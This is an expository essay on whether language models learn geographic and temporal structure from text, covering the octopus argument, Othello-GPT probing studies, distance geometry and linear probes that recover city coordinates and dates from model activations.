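# Geography and time in language models: structure fixed by the whole corpus and by no single text

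## The octopus argument and the objection that a recovered state is only a function of the input

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, acquire information from text about where places are and when people lived. A researcher can give a model only a city's name and estimate the city's rough latitude and longitude from the numbers the model computes. The name of a historical figure similarly reveals roughly when that person lived. The letters of "Lima" do not contain a latitude, so the information must come from patterns spread across a huge number of training documents.

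The finding bears on an older dispute about whether a system that has only ever processed text can have any grasp of the world the text is about. In 2020 two linguists argued that it cannot. Other researchers responded by recovering from models' internal numbers a state of affairs that the models were never given, such as the position on a game board. One objection is that the board position follows from the text the model did receive, so recovering it shows only that the model processed the text. Cities seem different, because a city's position does not follow from its name. Whether this difference matters depends on exactly what the objection is.

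### How a model learns, and how researchers read it

Developers train a language model on a corpus, the whole body of training text, which is split into tokens (words or pieces of words). The model takes a stretch of the corpus and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, often billions of numbers, to make the token that actually came next more probable, and repeats the process with the next stretch. Commercial chatbots get further training afterwards, but the dispute is mostly about what this first stage can teach.

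A trained model predicts how a prompt continues by passing it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes one vector, a list of numbers, for each token of the prompt. These vectors are the model's activations. Nobody decides in advance what any of the numbers represents.

To find out what they do stand for, researchers use probes. A probe is a simple predictor that takes an activation as its input and returns some property of interest. The researcher collects activations for many prompts where she already knows the right answer, fits the probe on some of them and tests it on the rest. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and adds up the results, $\hat{y} = w \cdot x + b$, and that is all it can do. For a quantity such as latitude, the usual score is

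$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2},$$

the share of the variation that the probe accounts for. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than guessing the average every time. For categories, such as the colour of a piece on a square, researchers report accuracy or error rate instead.

Static word vectors are older and simpler than a language model's activations. Methods such as word2vec and GloVe give each word one fixed vector, computed from how often words appear near each other in the corpus (co-occurrence). *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of "love", which is the subject of "love is blind" and the object in "greed can blind love". The word has the same static vector in both sentences, but a language model's activations for it differ.

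### Two islanders and an octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, built their argument on two definitions. Form is any observable realization of language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file, or movements of the mouth or hands. Meaning is the relation between form and something outside language. They formalized this relation as a set of pairs, $M \subseteq E \times I$, where each pair $(e, i)$ joins an expression $e$ to a communicative intent $i$ that a speaker can evoke with it. To understand is to retrieve $i$ given $e$. They also allowed for conventional meaning, the part that stays constant across a phrase's uses, but required that it also have an interpretation, such as a way to test its truth against a model of the world. In both cases, one end of the relation lies outside language, and a corpus contains only the expressions.

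In the octopus argument, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages over an underwater telegraph cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and has never seen anything on the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns, and in time it predicts B's replies with great accuracy. It then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

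O handles small talk well. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for comments. O has no idea what "rope" or "coconut" refer to, so it replies "Cool idea, great job!", which B used to say when A talked about ropes and nails. A may well accept this, but only because she interprets the reply herself. Finally, an angry bear chases A, who has a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon. Bender and Koller held that O must fail here, since the task requires mapping words to real things. They concluded, by argument and not by experiment, that no system trained only on form can learn meaning.

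The octopus argument contains two claims. One is a forecast about behaviour. When Bender and Koller gave the bear emergency to GPT-2, a 2019 model, it replied "You're not going to get away with this!" Current models give usable advice in such cases, so the emergency no longer distinguishes the octopus from B. The octopus also had only two people to listen to, although Bender and Koller denied that more text would help. The other claim is about what a corpus can supply in principle, and good behaviour does not refute it. Bender and Koller illustrated it with a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub, without compilers or sample inputs and outputs, and then asked to run a program. They deliberately chose a test they called ridiculous and patently unfair, because the training data did not contain what the model would need.

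Bender and Koller did concede that whatever O learned reflects the islanders' intents and the meaning relation. They expected the reflection to be weak, something like knowing which words are similar to which. How much information such a reflection can contain is an empirical question, and two years later an experiment on a board game gave a surprising answer.

### A board read out of a list of moves

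Othello is a two-player game on an eight-by-eight board. On each move, a player places a disc so that it traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between it and another of the player's own discs, and the trapped discs change colour. A move can therefore change squares far from the square where the disc is placed.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of moves, such as E3, D3, C4, and each of the 60 playable squares had its own token. The model received no rules, no board and no indication that E3 and E4 are neighbours. After training, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. When Li and colleagues removed every game that opened with C5, a quarter of all possible games, from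 the training set, the error rate on the test games was still only 0.02%, so memorization does not explain the result.

They then trained probes to tell from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes had error rates above 20% at every layer. Probes with one hidden layer, which can compute more complicated functions, got down to 1.7%, while the same kind of probe on an untrained network stayed around 26%.

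Li and colleagues then altered the activations in the middle of a run until the probe decoded a board with one square changed, and let the model carry on. Its predictions now fitted the altered board, with an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 when the unaltered predictions were scored against the same board. The intervention also worked for boards that no legal sequence of moves can produce, with 0.06 errors against 2.59. This is the most telling result in the study, because in those cases the later layers have no list of moves to fall back on. In *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?*, an essay in the online magazine The Gradient, Kenneth Li offered a crow as a counterpart to the octopus, though he declined to say whether the crow understands anything. The crow sits outside a window, hears two players call their moves and begins to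 call legal moves of its own. Someone finds birdseed on the sill laid out like the current position, and when the seeds are rearranged, the crow's next call fits the new arrangement.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes work after all, because the model encodes each square relative to the player whose turn it is, as "mine", "yours" or "empty". With those labels, a linear probe reached 99.6% accuracy, and adding a single vector at each layer was enough to flip a disc in the model's encoded board. Late in the game, the model often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the full board, so it does not always rely on the full board to predict moves.

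Some have taken all this as a direct answer to Bender and Koller. *Does AI Understand the World*, an essay from DeepLearning.AI, treats Othello-GPT as a compelling demonstration that language models build models of the world. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the training with seven language models and found that a linear map carries one model's activations onto another's with similarities between 69% and 97%. They presented their results as a counter-example to the claim that a text-only model cannot connect symbols to what they stand for. That conclusion seems premature, because two models trained on the same lists of moves could represent a structure in those lists in closely similar ways whether or not the structure is connected to anything else.

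### The objection, premise by premise

This is where the input-function objection comes in. Written out, it runs:

1. Once the rules of Othello are fixed, the list of moves determines the board.
2. Whatever the input determines is only the form of the input in another encoding.
3. A system that holds only form, however encoded, has no contact with a world.
4. So recovering the board from the model's activations shows no contact with a world.

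No published text appears to state the whole argument, though each piece of it has an owner or a near neighbour.

Nobody disputes premise 1. Li and colleagues chose the board as a target partly because it is easy to write a program that computes it from the moves, and *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) states that the moves and rules together determine a unique board. The board is a prompt-level state, meaning that anyone who knows the rules can work it out from the prompt. But the prompt does not contain the rules, so whatever Othello-GPT has learned of them had to come from millions of games.

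Premise 3 is Bender and Koller's, in close to their own wording. They also came close to stating premise 2. When they responded to the objection that they had defined meaning too narrowly, they wrote that meaning cannot be a relation between form and some "deep syntax", such as a graph of the semantic dependencies in a sentence. They granted that a model could perhaps learn such graphs from form alone. On this view, a structure derived from form still counts as form, however elaborate the derivation. They were writing about sentences, and before Othello-GPT, so applying this view to boards extends what they said.

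Pimentel and colleagues give the nearest formal statement of premise 2. Let $S$ be a sentence, $T$ some property of it, and $f(S)$ the activations that a model computes from it. The mutual information $I(T;S)$ measures how much knowing $S$ reduces uncertainty about $T$. Processing can lose information but cannot add any, so $I(T;S) \ge I(T;f(S))$. Two different sentences practically never produce identical activations, so one could in principle recover the sentence from its activations. The inequality therefore also holds in the other direction, and the activations contain exactly as much information about the property as the sentence does.

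In Othello, the moves contain all the information about the board, and so do the activations of any network that keeps different games distinct, even one with random parameters. A sufficiently powerful probe could therefore recover the board from any of them. But Pimentel and colleagues also pointed out that a model can make information easier to extract without adding to it. They left others to define ease of extraction. The probes on Othello-GPT at least measure something like it, since the trained and untrained networks receive the same moves, but the probes' error rates are 1.7% on the trained network and about 26% on the untrained one.

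The objection depends heavily on the word "only" in premise 2. The prime factors of a large number follow from the number, but nobody would say that a machine which finds them has merely copied its input. Someone who holds the objection can accept this and still coherently argue that the model has done real computation, but that computation on form can only produce more form. They then need a further reason why text is special, because every state inside every network is a function of that network's input. If that alone ruled out contact with the world, a robot that works out the layout of a room from camera images would have no contact with the room either.

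The objection is easily confused with a complaint about method, that the probe, rather than the model, may be working out the board. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, gave this as her reason for being unimpressed by the first Othello results. If the activations were just a compressed list of the moves, a strong nonlinear probe trained on the correct boards could learn to unpack the list and work out the board itself. The linear probes of Nanda and colleagues made her reconsider, because a linear probe is too weak to do that.

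Jin and Rinard (2023) call this suspicion the syntactic record hypothesis and test it in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*. They trained a model on short programs that steer a robot around a grid, each preceded by examples of the grid before and after the run. The text never showed the steps in between, but probes could still recover the robot's intermediate position and direction, and whether an obstacle stood in front of it, from the activations. Jin and Rinard then changed what the commands mean, recomputed the robot's path and trained new probes on the old activations. If the activations recorded only the commands, the new probes should have been as accurate as the old ones. With a one-hidden-layer probe, the score fell from 79.1 to 76.7 when left and right turns were swapped, and to 66.7 when the commands' meanings were thoroughly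 scrambled. The first drop is small, as expected, since the new path is mostly a mirror image of the old one.

This is decent evidence that the model does much of the decoding. It doesn't weaken the objection that the recovered state is only a function of the input, which applies whether or not the model does the decoding. The robot's path follows from the starting grid and the commands, just as the board follows from the moves.

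In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), two of them senior members of the original Othello team, propose a milder condition to exclude world models that are a trivial consequence of the data. It excludes only states that follow *easily* from the input, whereas premise 2 excludes every state that follows from it. If a probe $g$ reads a state off the activations $f_1(x)$, they count the state as learned only when no equally simple function $h$ reads it directly off the input, with $h(x) = g(f_1(x))$. For linear probes, whether an Othello square is occupied fails this test, because a square fills when someone plays there and never empties again, which makes occupancy a linear function of the moves. The square's colour is not a linear function of the moves, so it passes.

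City names cast doubt on premise 1, which nobody disputed. The rules of a game are enough to work out the board from a list of moves, but no comparable rules lead from the word "Lima" to twelve degrees south. A gazetteer would give the latitude, but only because it already contains the answer. So when a probe recovers coordinates from the activations for a bare name, the prompt cannot have determined them in the way that moves determine a board. Someone might reply that the corpus determined them instead. This leaves open whether the objection fails for cities or only shifts from the prompt to the corpus.

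## When a structure is fixed by many texts together and by none alone

If the prompt "Lima" does not determine a latitude, the corpus presumably does. One encyclopedia article may state the latitude, and the model may have memorized it. Or the latitude may follow from thousands of remarks about flights, neighbouring countries and the weather, none of which mentions it. Only in the second case would the latitude be part of a structure fixed by the corpus as a whole.

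### What comes from the prompt and what from the corpus

Let $x$ be the prompt, $D$ the corpus and $\theta(D)$ the weights (the model's parameters) that come out of training on $D$. The activation at a given layer and token is then

$$h = f(x;\theta(D)).$$

*Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) uses nearly the same notation, $f(z;\theta^*(S'))$, for the output of a model trained on part of a data set. The corpus can affect $h$ only through the weights, which are fixed after training. To find the source of a property of $h$, one can vary either $D$ or $x$ while holding the other fixed.

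In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) trained 300,000 small image classifiers, networks that sort pictures into categories, each on a random half of a standard collection of 50,000 pictures. They recorded how every network classified the same test pictures. A linear formula that used only the list of training pictures in each half predicted the average result for a given test picture with a correlation above 0.99. For about half of the test pictures, removing fewer than 200 well-chosen training pictures was enough to make the networks misclassify that picture. The result also depends on the random seed that training starts from, so Ilyas and colleagues treated it as a random variable. Strictly, $\theta$ therefore depends on more than $D$, and if a property appears with some seeds and not others, the corpus alone does not determine it.

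Retraining a large language model that often is too expensive, but the result is easy to predict in a simple case. Suppose we swap the words "Lima" and "Oslo" throughout a corpus and train a new model. The prompt "Lima" has the same letters as before, but everything the model could learn about the word now describes a city at sixty degrees north. If a probe fitted on other cities returns roughly that latitude for "Lima", the latitude came from $D$. If we instead delete every sentence that mentions Lima, the model has only the letters to work from, and can perhaps guess that the word looks Spanish.

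In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran the same place names through two families of language models, Llama-2 and Pythia. Their probes recovered locations much better from Llama-2. They suspect this is because Llama-2 was trained on 2 trillion tokens and Pythia on only 300 billion. The two families differ in other ways too, so the comparison is at best suggestive evidence that corpus size explains the gap.

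In Othello, the board depends on the list of moves, but it can also depend on the training corpus. If Othello-GPT had trained on a variant in which trapped discs keep their colour, the same moves would lead to a different position.

The model also has to learn the layout of the board from the corpus, though no single game lists which squares are neighbours. In an appendix, Li and colleagues plotted the weights their probes had learned for each square and drew lines between neighbouring squares. The result looked something like the board's grid. However, even probes on an untrained network gave a jumbled version of the grid, so the plot is weak evidence about what the model had learned.

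Sometimes a layout comes from the prompt rather than the corpus. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations* (2025), researchers placed unrelated words such as "apple", "sand" and "math" at random on a grid, then prompted a model with the words visited on a random walk between neighbouring squares. The model's activations for these words took on the arrangement of the grid, although the training data had given the words only their meanings and not these neighbours.

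### A definition

A number memorized from one article depends on $D$, so $h$ can depend on $D$ without reflecting a structure spread over the corpus. The definition therefore also needs a condition on single texts.

Call a layout an assignment of positions to a set of things, such as coordinates to cities or years to people. A text is compatible with a layout if the text could be true of a world laid out that way. Let $L(T)$ be the set of layouts compatible with every text in a collection $T$. A layout is a corpus-level structure when

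- $L(D)$ contains just one layout, apart from differences that one has agreed to ignore;
- $L(\{x\})$ contains many layouts, so the prompt does not fix it;
- $L(\{d\})$ contains many layouts for every single text $d$ in $D$.

For a prompt-level state, by contrast, $L(\{x\})$ already contains just one.

Compatibility always assumes some background, such as the rules of Othello or the knowledge that "3 km from" states a distance. The background may include such general rules and meanings, but not the answers. If it could include a gazetteer, even the prompt "Lima" would fix a latitude.

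The definition also applies to texts, not models. A corpus may fix a layout that a given model fails to learn, so researchers still need probes to check whether the model has learned it.

The closest precedent is *Connecting the Dots* (2024), in which a hidden quantity generates many training documents and "no individual document provides this information". In its best-known case, the documents describe a hidden city only through its relation to other cities. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026) separates the world, the data and the model's input more formally. The world is a set of entities with hidden attributes, here cities and their coordinates. The training data are the results of calculations on those attributes, such as the distance between two numbered cities. The model receives the cities' numbers and the results, but not the coordinates.

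### Four towns and six texts

A small example shows how texts can do this. Four towns, P, Q, R and S, stand in that order around a rectangle of 3 by 4 km. The corpus consists of six texts, and each states one distance:

- P to Q and R to S are 3 km;
- Q to R and S to P are 4 km;
- P to R and Q to S, the diagonals, are 5 km.

No text gives a position. "P is 3 km from Q" leaves R and S free to be anywhere.

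A standard method called classical multidimensional scaling recovers the layout from the distances. Dokmanić, Parhizkar and colleagues (2015), in *Euclidean Distance Matrices*, set it out in a tutorial for engineers. It begins by squaring the distances and writing them in a table, with one row and one column for each town:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 9 & 25 & 16\\ 9 & 0 & 16 & 25\\ 25 & 16 & 0 & 9\\ 16 & 25 & 9 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

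The next step is double-centring. From each entry, subtract the average of its row and the average of its column, add the average of the whole table, and multiply by $-\tfrac12$. All these averages are 12.5 here, so an entry $m$ simply becomes $-\tfrac12(m-12.5)$:

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 6.25 & 1.75 & -6.25 & -1.75\\ 1.75 & 6.25 & -1.75 & -6.25\\ -6.25 & -1.75 & 6.25 & 1.75\\ -1.75 & -6.25 & 1.75 & 6.25 \end{pmatrix}$$

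Each entry of $G$ is the dot product of two towns' positions, measured from the centre of the group. Its diagonal entries are the towns' squared distances from the centre. Each town is 2.5 from the centre, half the rectangle's diagonal, and 2.5 squared is 6.25.

The last step is to find the eigenvectors of $G$, the vectors that $G$ only stretches, and its eigenvalues, the factors by which it stretches them. The eigenvalues are 16, 9, 0 and 0. The eigenvectors for 16 and 9, scaled to length 1, are $\tfrac12(1,1,-1,-1)$ and $\tfrac12(1,-1,-1,1)$. Multiplying each by the square root of its eigenvalue gives one coordinate of every town: $(2,2,-2,-2)$ and $(1.5,-1.5,-1.5,1.5)$. With the shorter direction first, P is at (1.5, 2), Q at (−1.5, 2), R at (−1.5, −2) and S at (1.5, −2). These are the corners of the rectangle. Only two eigenvalues are nonzero, so the towns fit on a flat map, which none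 of the texts mentioned.

Without the text that gives the distance from Q to S, the other five still fix the triangles PQR and PRS, which share the side PR. But they do not determine whether Q and S are on the same side of PR. If P is at (0, 0), R at (5, 0) and Q at (1.8, 2.4), then S is at either (3.2, −2.4) or (3.2, 2.4). Q and S are 5 km apart in the first case and 1.4 km apart in the second. The sixth text determines which case is correct, although on its own it gives no information about P or R.

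The same happens if a side is withheld. The other five texts would fit a length of about 8.5 as well as the true 3, or about 7.2 as well as the true 4. So all six texts are needed, and no single text comes close to being enough.

Finding positions from some of the distances between them is an old problem. *Euclidean distance geometry and applications* (Liberti, Lavor and colleagues, 2012) traces its first explicit statement to a 1978 paper about locating "geographically distributed objects". A set of distances can allow no layout, finitely many or uncountably many, if layouts that differ only by a shift, a rotation or a reflection count as the same (Kupperschmitt and Liberti, 2026, *On Saxe's theorems about the complexity of the Distance Geometry Problem*). Geometers call an arrangement rigid if there are finitely many layouts, as with five of the six distances, and globally rigid if there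 is exactly one. Without the two diagonals, the four sides form a hinged frame that can lean over continuously, so there are uncountably many layouts. A misprint of 9 km for one diagonal would leave no layout, since no triangle has sides of 3, 4 and 9 km.

A natural corpus is full of such misprints and approximations, so it will rarely fit any layout exactly. In practice, we look for the layout that fits best, and multidimensional scaling tolerates errors fairly well. Dokmanić and colleagues applied it to the train times between five Swiss cities, such as 33 minutes from Lausanne to Geneva and 158 from Geneva to Zürich. These times are an imperfect measure of distance because trains differ in speed and tracks bend around lakes, but the method keeps only the largest eigenvalues and discards the rest as error. After rotation and scaling, the resulting layout closely matched the real map.

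A natural corpus is also far more redundant than the example. Four towns have six distances between them, and their layout takes five numbers to describe (eight coordinates, minus two because the whole map can be shifted and one because it can be rotated). A hundred towns have 4,950 distances, but their layout takes only 197 numbers. If a large corpus states many of those distances, removing one text would usually not change the layout.

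Even if a corpus fixes a layout, that layout may be hard to find. The eigenvalue method needs the distance between every pair of points. When only some distances are available, just deciding whether any layout fits them is NP-hard, as the computer scientist James Saxe showed in 1979, so no known method is fast in every case. Kupperschmitt and Liberti work through his proofs, including one that it is also hard to tell whether a layout already found is the only one. Training therefore may not find the layout that the texts jointly fix.

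### What distances leave open

In the coordinates above, the centre of the rectangle is at (0, 0) only because double-centring places it there. Moving all four towns 100 km in the same direction, rotating the map or mirroring it leaves the six distances unchanged.

The algebra is short. Put the positions into a matrix $X$, one column per town. A shift adds the same vector to every column, and it cancels when one subtracts two positions to get a distance. A rotation or reflection multiplies $X$ by a matrix $U$ with $U^\top U = I$. The distances depend on $X$ only through the table of dot products $X^\top X$, and

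$$(UX)^\top(UX) = X^\top U^\top U X = X^\top X.$$

So distances fix a layout only up to shift, rotation and reflection, however many of them a corpus contains. The towns P, Q, R and S run clockwise on one map and anticlockwise on its mirror image, so turning one map never makes it match the other. The difference is easy to overlook here because the towns form a rectangle, which looks the same in a mirror.

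Known positions, which Dokmanić and colleagues call anchors, can fix the layout's shift, rotation and reflection. In the plane, two anchors fix the shift and rotation but still allow a reflection across the line that joins them. A third anchor off that line rules out the reflection. Fitting a linear probe is very similar, because the researcher uses places whose coordinates she already knows, and the probe can shift, rotate and mirror whatever layout the activations contain. The probe's success therefore does not show that the activations themselves fix the shift, rotation or reflection.

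Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, found that the same limit applies to co-occurrence as to stated distances. They assumed that the co-occurrence of place names, adjusted for how common each name is, depends only on the distance between the places. They pointed out that rigid movements of the map then leave the whole co-occurrence table unchanged. Real texts also contain phrases such as "north of" and "on the east coast", which let a reader who knows which way east is tell a map from its mirror image. How the word "east" could be connected to the actual direction is a question about reference, which more distances cannot settle.

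### Coins, populations and gazetteers

One case that fits the definition less neatly than four towns do is a tendency that no single text reveals. In one task in *Connecting the Dots*, a model trains on the results of individual flips of a biased coin. If the coin lands heads 70% of the time, a single head is only 1.4 times as likely with this coin as with a fair one, so it is very weak evidence of bias. Seventy heads in a hundred flips are about 3,700 times as likely. The flips jointly support a value that no single flip supports, so the bias counts as corpus-level if "fixing" it can mean confining it to a narrow range, since even a hundred flips leave an uncertainty of about nine percentage points either way. A fact that one text states and no other text bears on, such as the year a village church got its bell, depends on the corpus just as much, but that one text fixes it.

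A harder case is a prompt that contains all six texts about the four towns. The rectangle is then a prompt-level state, so a structure is corpus-level only relative to a particular division of the texts between corpus and prompt. The division can matter a lot in practice. *Connecting the Dots* tested GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model, by putting up to 200 of the training documents in its prompt instead of training it on them, and had it answer without reasoning step by step. On all five tasks it did worse than after training, and it essentially failed on the hidden cities and the coins. Training used far more documents, about 5,000 for each hidden city, though going from 10 to 200 documents in the prompt had hardly helped. The result reflects what GPT-3.5 could do in one pass more than it reflects the structure, which is the same whether the texts are in the corpus or the prompt.

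Population poses a different problem because it changes. Park defines a world update as a change to the entities or their attributes that carries through to all the data. A natural corpus isn't updated this way. It contains both the 1990 census and the 2020 census, and no layout that gives each city a single population is compatible with both. Attaching a year to each figure removes the contradiction, but then the figures are mostly separate facts, and one city's population does little to constrain another's. Rough size may still be corpus-level, since texts mention large cities more often and in different contexts. Locations and dates of death cause fewer problems because they rarely change and texts contain many relations that tie them together.

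An encyclopedia that prints Lima's coordinates is the most difficult case for the claim about cities, because that one text fixes Lima's position, so the position by itself is not corpus-level. Such cases must be common. Gurnee and Tegmark took their nearly 40,000 world places from DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia, and kept only those whose Wikipedia articles had at least 5,000 page views over three years. Wikipedia articles about places usually give coordinates, so unless the developers removed them, the models' training data probably included many of the answers. For about a quarter of the places, the prompt also included a state or province, as in "Iowa's Dallas County". That narrows down the location, but the model still has to learn from the corpus where Iowa is.

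A gazetteer that prints every coordinate is worse, since it fixes the whole layout on its own. By the definition, a corpus that contains one has no corpus-level map of those places, even if its other texts would fix the same map many times over. This seems strict but right, because if a model trained on that corpus had a map, we couldn't attribute the map to the other texts without removing the gazetteer and training again.

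Whether a single text fixes the layout also depends on what counts as one text. If we split the gazetteer into single lines, it becomes thousands of texts that each fix the position of one city. None of them fixes the layout, but only in the trivial sense that no page of a phone book contains all the phone numbers.

A map differs from a phone book because texts about places constrain one another. To test for this, one can delete every text that prints Lima's coordinates and check whether the remaining texts still narrow its location to a small region. Texts about its distance from Quito, the countries around Peru and the coast it stands on would do so. A phone number could not be recovered from the other entries if its own were deleted.

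Karkada and colleagues tried this kind of deletion on the months of the year. Static word vectors trained on Wikipedia arrange the months in a circle. After every sentence containing two months was removed, vectors with a moderate number of dimensions still showed the circle, because many other words vary with the season and those were enough to preserve it. The experiment tested months rather than cities, but it shows that a natural corpus can hold a layout redundantly.

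For natural corpora, "not fixed by any single text" describes the whole layout of cities. No single text places all the cities, and the many texts that place some of them constrain where the rest can be. The phrase cannot apply to each coordinate separately, because reference works print too many of them.

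## Coordinates and dates read out of language models

### Maps from newspapers and word vectors

Researchers drew rough maps from ordinary text long before large language models existed. In *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, Louwerse and Zwaan (2009) studied 50 large US cities using samples of three newspapers from the mid-1990s, each three to five million words long. They used latent semantic analysis, which counts how often each word occurs in each paragraph and compresses the counts into one vector per word, in this case with 300 numbers. Two cities get similar vectors if they appear among similar words, even if no paragraph mentions both. Louwerse and Zwaan measured the similarity of every pair of cities and applied multidimensional scaling to these similarities, as with the distances between the four towns.

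The maps were crude. For the Wall Street Journal, one axis had a correlation of 0.61 with true longitude and the other a correlation of 0.32 with latitude. The corresponding figures were 0.29 and 0.40 for the New York Times, and 0.32 and 0.44 for the Los Angeles Times. Squaring a correlation gives the R² of the best-fitting line, so even the strongest correlation here explains only 37% of the variation. When 28 students in Memphis marked the same cities from memory, their averaged marks had correlations of 0.81 and 0.83 with the true positions. Population was easier to recover because newspapers mention large cities more often. The correlation between a city's population and its number of mentions ranged from 0.61 to 0.85.

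Newspaper stories often open with a city and its state, so Memphis and Nashville might have looked alike only because "Tennessee" follows both. To check this, Louwerse and Zwaan also counted how often the cities' names appeared within four or five words of each other in a trillion-word web corpus. The correlations were 0.36 and 0.32, about the same as before.

Gupta, Boleda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes*, used a method closer to modern probing. They took word2vec vectors for 260 countries and 1,645 cities, trained a regression to predict the places' entries in Freebase, a public database of facts, and tested it on places it had not seen. For countries' latitude and longitude, the typical prediction was off by 7% of the length of the ranked list, compared with 30% for guessing the mean. For cities, distances between the predicted positions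 correlated with true distances at 0.88.

The regression did slightly worse than guessing the mean when it predicted countries' numeric ISO codes, which are assigned in roughly alphabetical order. It predicted telephone calling codes well, because codes that begin with 2 are mostly African and codes that begin with 4 are in western and northern Europe. So a regression on 1,000 inputs does not succeed at every target, but it does succeed where the way people write about a country bears on the answer. It also put Nauru and French Polynesia in the Indian Ocean, near Seychelles and Mauritius, and moved Central American countries towards South America. One would expect these mistakes if the layout was inferred from how people write about places rather than copied from coordinates.

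The first tests on language models were disappointing. Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, put the names of 3,527 cities into sentences such as "He lives in X" and trained probes on the activations of GPT-2 and of BERT and RoBERTa, two models that learn by filling in missing words. A linear probe missed by an average of 3,077 km for the larger BERT, 3,447 km for word2vec and 4,498 km for GPT-2. When the probe was a small neural network, the error was smaller for word2vec, at 2,612 km, than for any of the language models. Probes trained on shuffled coordinates missed by about 7,000 to 8,000 km, so all the models contained some geographic information, enough to get the continent roughly right.

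The comparison is not quite fair to the language models, since word2vec trained on 150 billion words of news and BERT on about 3.3 billion. The larger versions of BERT and RoBERTa also beat the smaller ones, and Liétard and colleagues took this as a sign that the information could be learned.

### Six data sets and one regression

Two years later, Gurnee and Tegmark tested models with up to 70 billion parameters and about ten times as many places. They assembled six data sets, three of places and three of things with dates. The table gives the R² of linear probes on the three Llama-2 models, taken 60% of the way through the layers of each model.

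| Data set | Items | What the probe predicts | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | latitude and longitude | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 |
| US places | 29,997 | latitude and longitude | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 |
| New York City places | 19,838 | latitude and longitude | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | year of death | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | release date | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.885 |
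| News headlines | 28,389 | publication date | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.746 |

The New York list came from the city government and includes schools, churches, bridges and public housing. The historical figures died between 1000 BC and AD 2000, with at most 350 from any decade. The songs, films and books date from 1950 to 2020, and the headlines appeared in The New York Times between 2010 and 2020. When Gurnee and Tegmark divided the data into training and test sets, they put all works by one creator in the same set, and did the same with the buildings of one New York complex, such as a university. Otherwise a probe could have dated one Queen song from its resemblance to another.

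They ran every name through the model and saved the activation of its last token at each layer. In these models an activation depends only on its own token and the ones before it, so the last token is the first point at which the model has processed the whole name. For $n$ names this gives a table $A$ with $n$ rows and between 4,096 and 8,192 columns, depending on the model. A second table $Y$ holds the right answers, in two columns for places and one for dates. The probe is the matrix of weights $W$ that minimizes

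$$\lVert Y - AW\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W\rVert^2.$$

The first term is the total squared error. The second penalizes large weights, which makes this a ridge regression. Without it, a probe with thousands of weights for each coordinate could fit accidents of the training names. Setting the derivative to zero gives $(A^\top A + \lambda I)W = A^\top Y$, and so

$$\hat{W} = (A^\top A + \lambda I)^{-1}A^\top Y.$$

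Gurnee and Tegmark chose $\lambda$ by checking how well the probe predicted each training name after fitting on all the others.

### What the scores mean

A score of 0.91 for the whole world does not mean the predictions are accurate enough to navigate by. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the experiment on Llama-2-7B and got 0.87 for world places and 0.78 for year of death, close to the published scores. On a somewhat smaller set of places, half of the predictions fell within about 760 km of the true location, roughly the distance from London to Zurich. For historical figures, the median error was 95 years. R² can still be high because these errors are small compared with the spread of the places over the entire globe and of the deaths over nearly 2,800 years.

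New York City has no such spread, and the probes did much worse there. Gurnee and Tegmark had expected this, since most of the places are obscure. They also noted that the 70B model's lead over the smaller ones was larger in New York than elsewhere, and suggested that large enough models might eventually form detailed maps of single cities.

Scores rise with model size in every row of the table. All three models trained on the same amount of text, so the 70B model presumably retained more of the structure that the corpus fixes. Larger models also have wider activations, which give a probe more numbers to work with. The extra width probably matters little, because when Barenholtz reduced the 7B model's activations from 4,096 numbers to 300, the scores fell by only 0.01 or 0.02.

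Within a model, the scores climb steadily through the first half of the layers and then level off. Part of the reason is that most names consist of several tokens, and before the first layer the vector at the last token represents only that token. In Llama-2-7B, Barenholtz found that this vector alone gives an R² of about 0.5 for places and 0.31 for year of death. But averaging the initial vectors of all the tokens in a name gives only 0.5 to 0.6, so the layers must do more than combine the tokens. Earlier research on how models recall facts found that the early and middle layers add information about a named subject, typically at its last token. The rise and plateau are what one would expect if the layers add locations and dates in the same way.

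More flexible probes hardly helped. Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes with a hidden layer of 256 units, which raised the score for world places in the 70B model from 0.911 to 0.926 but lowered it for New York from 0.359 to 0.312. Such a probe can approximate any linear one, so it probably scored lower on New York because it overfitted its training data. The hidden layer should have helped much more if locations were encoded in a nonlinear form, as the colours of Othello discs at first seemed to be.

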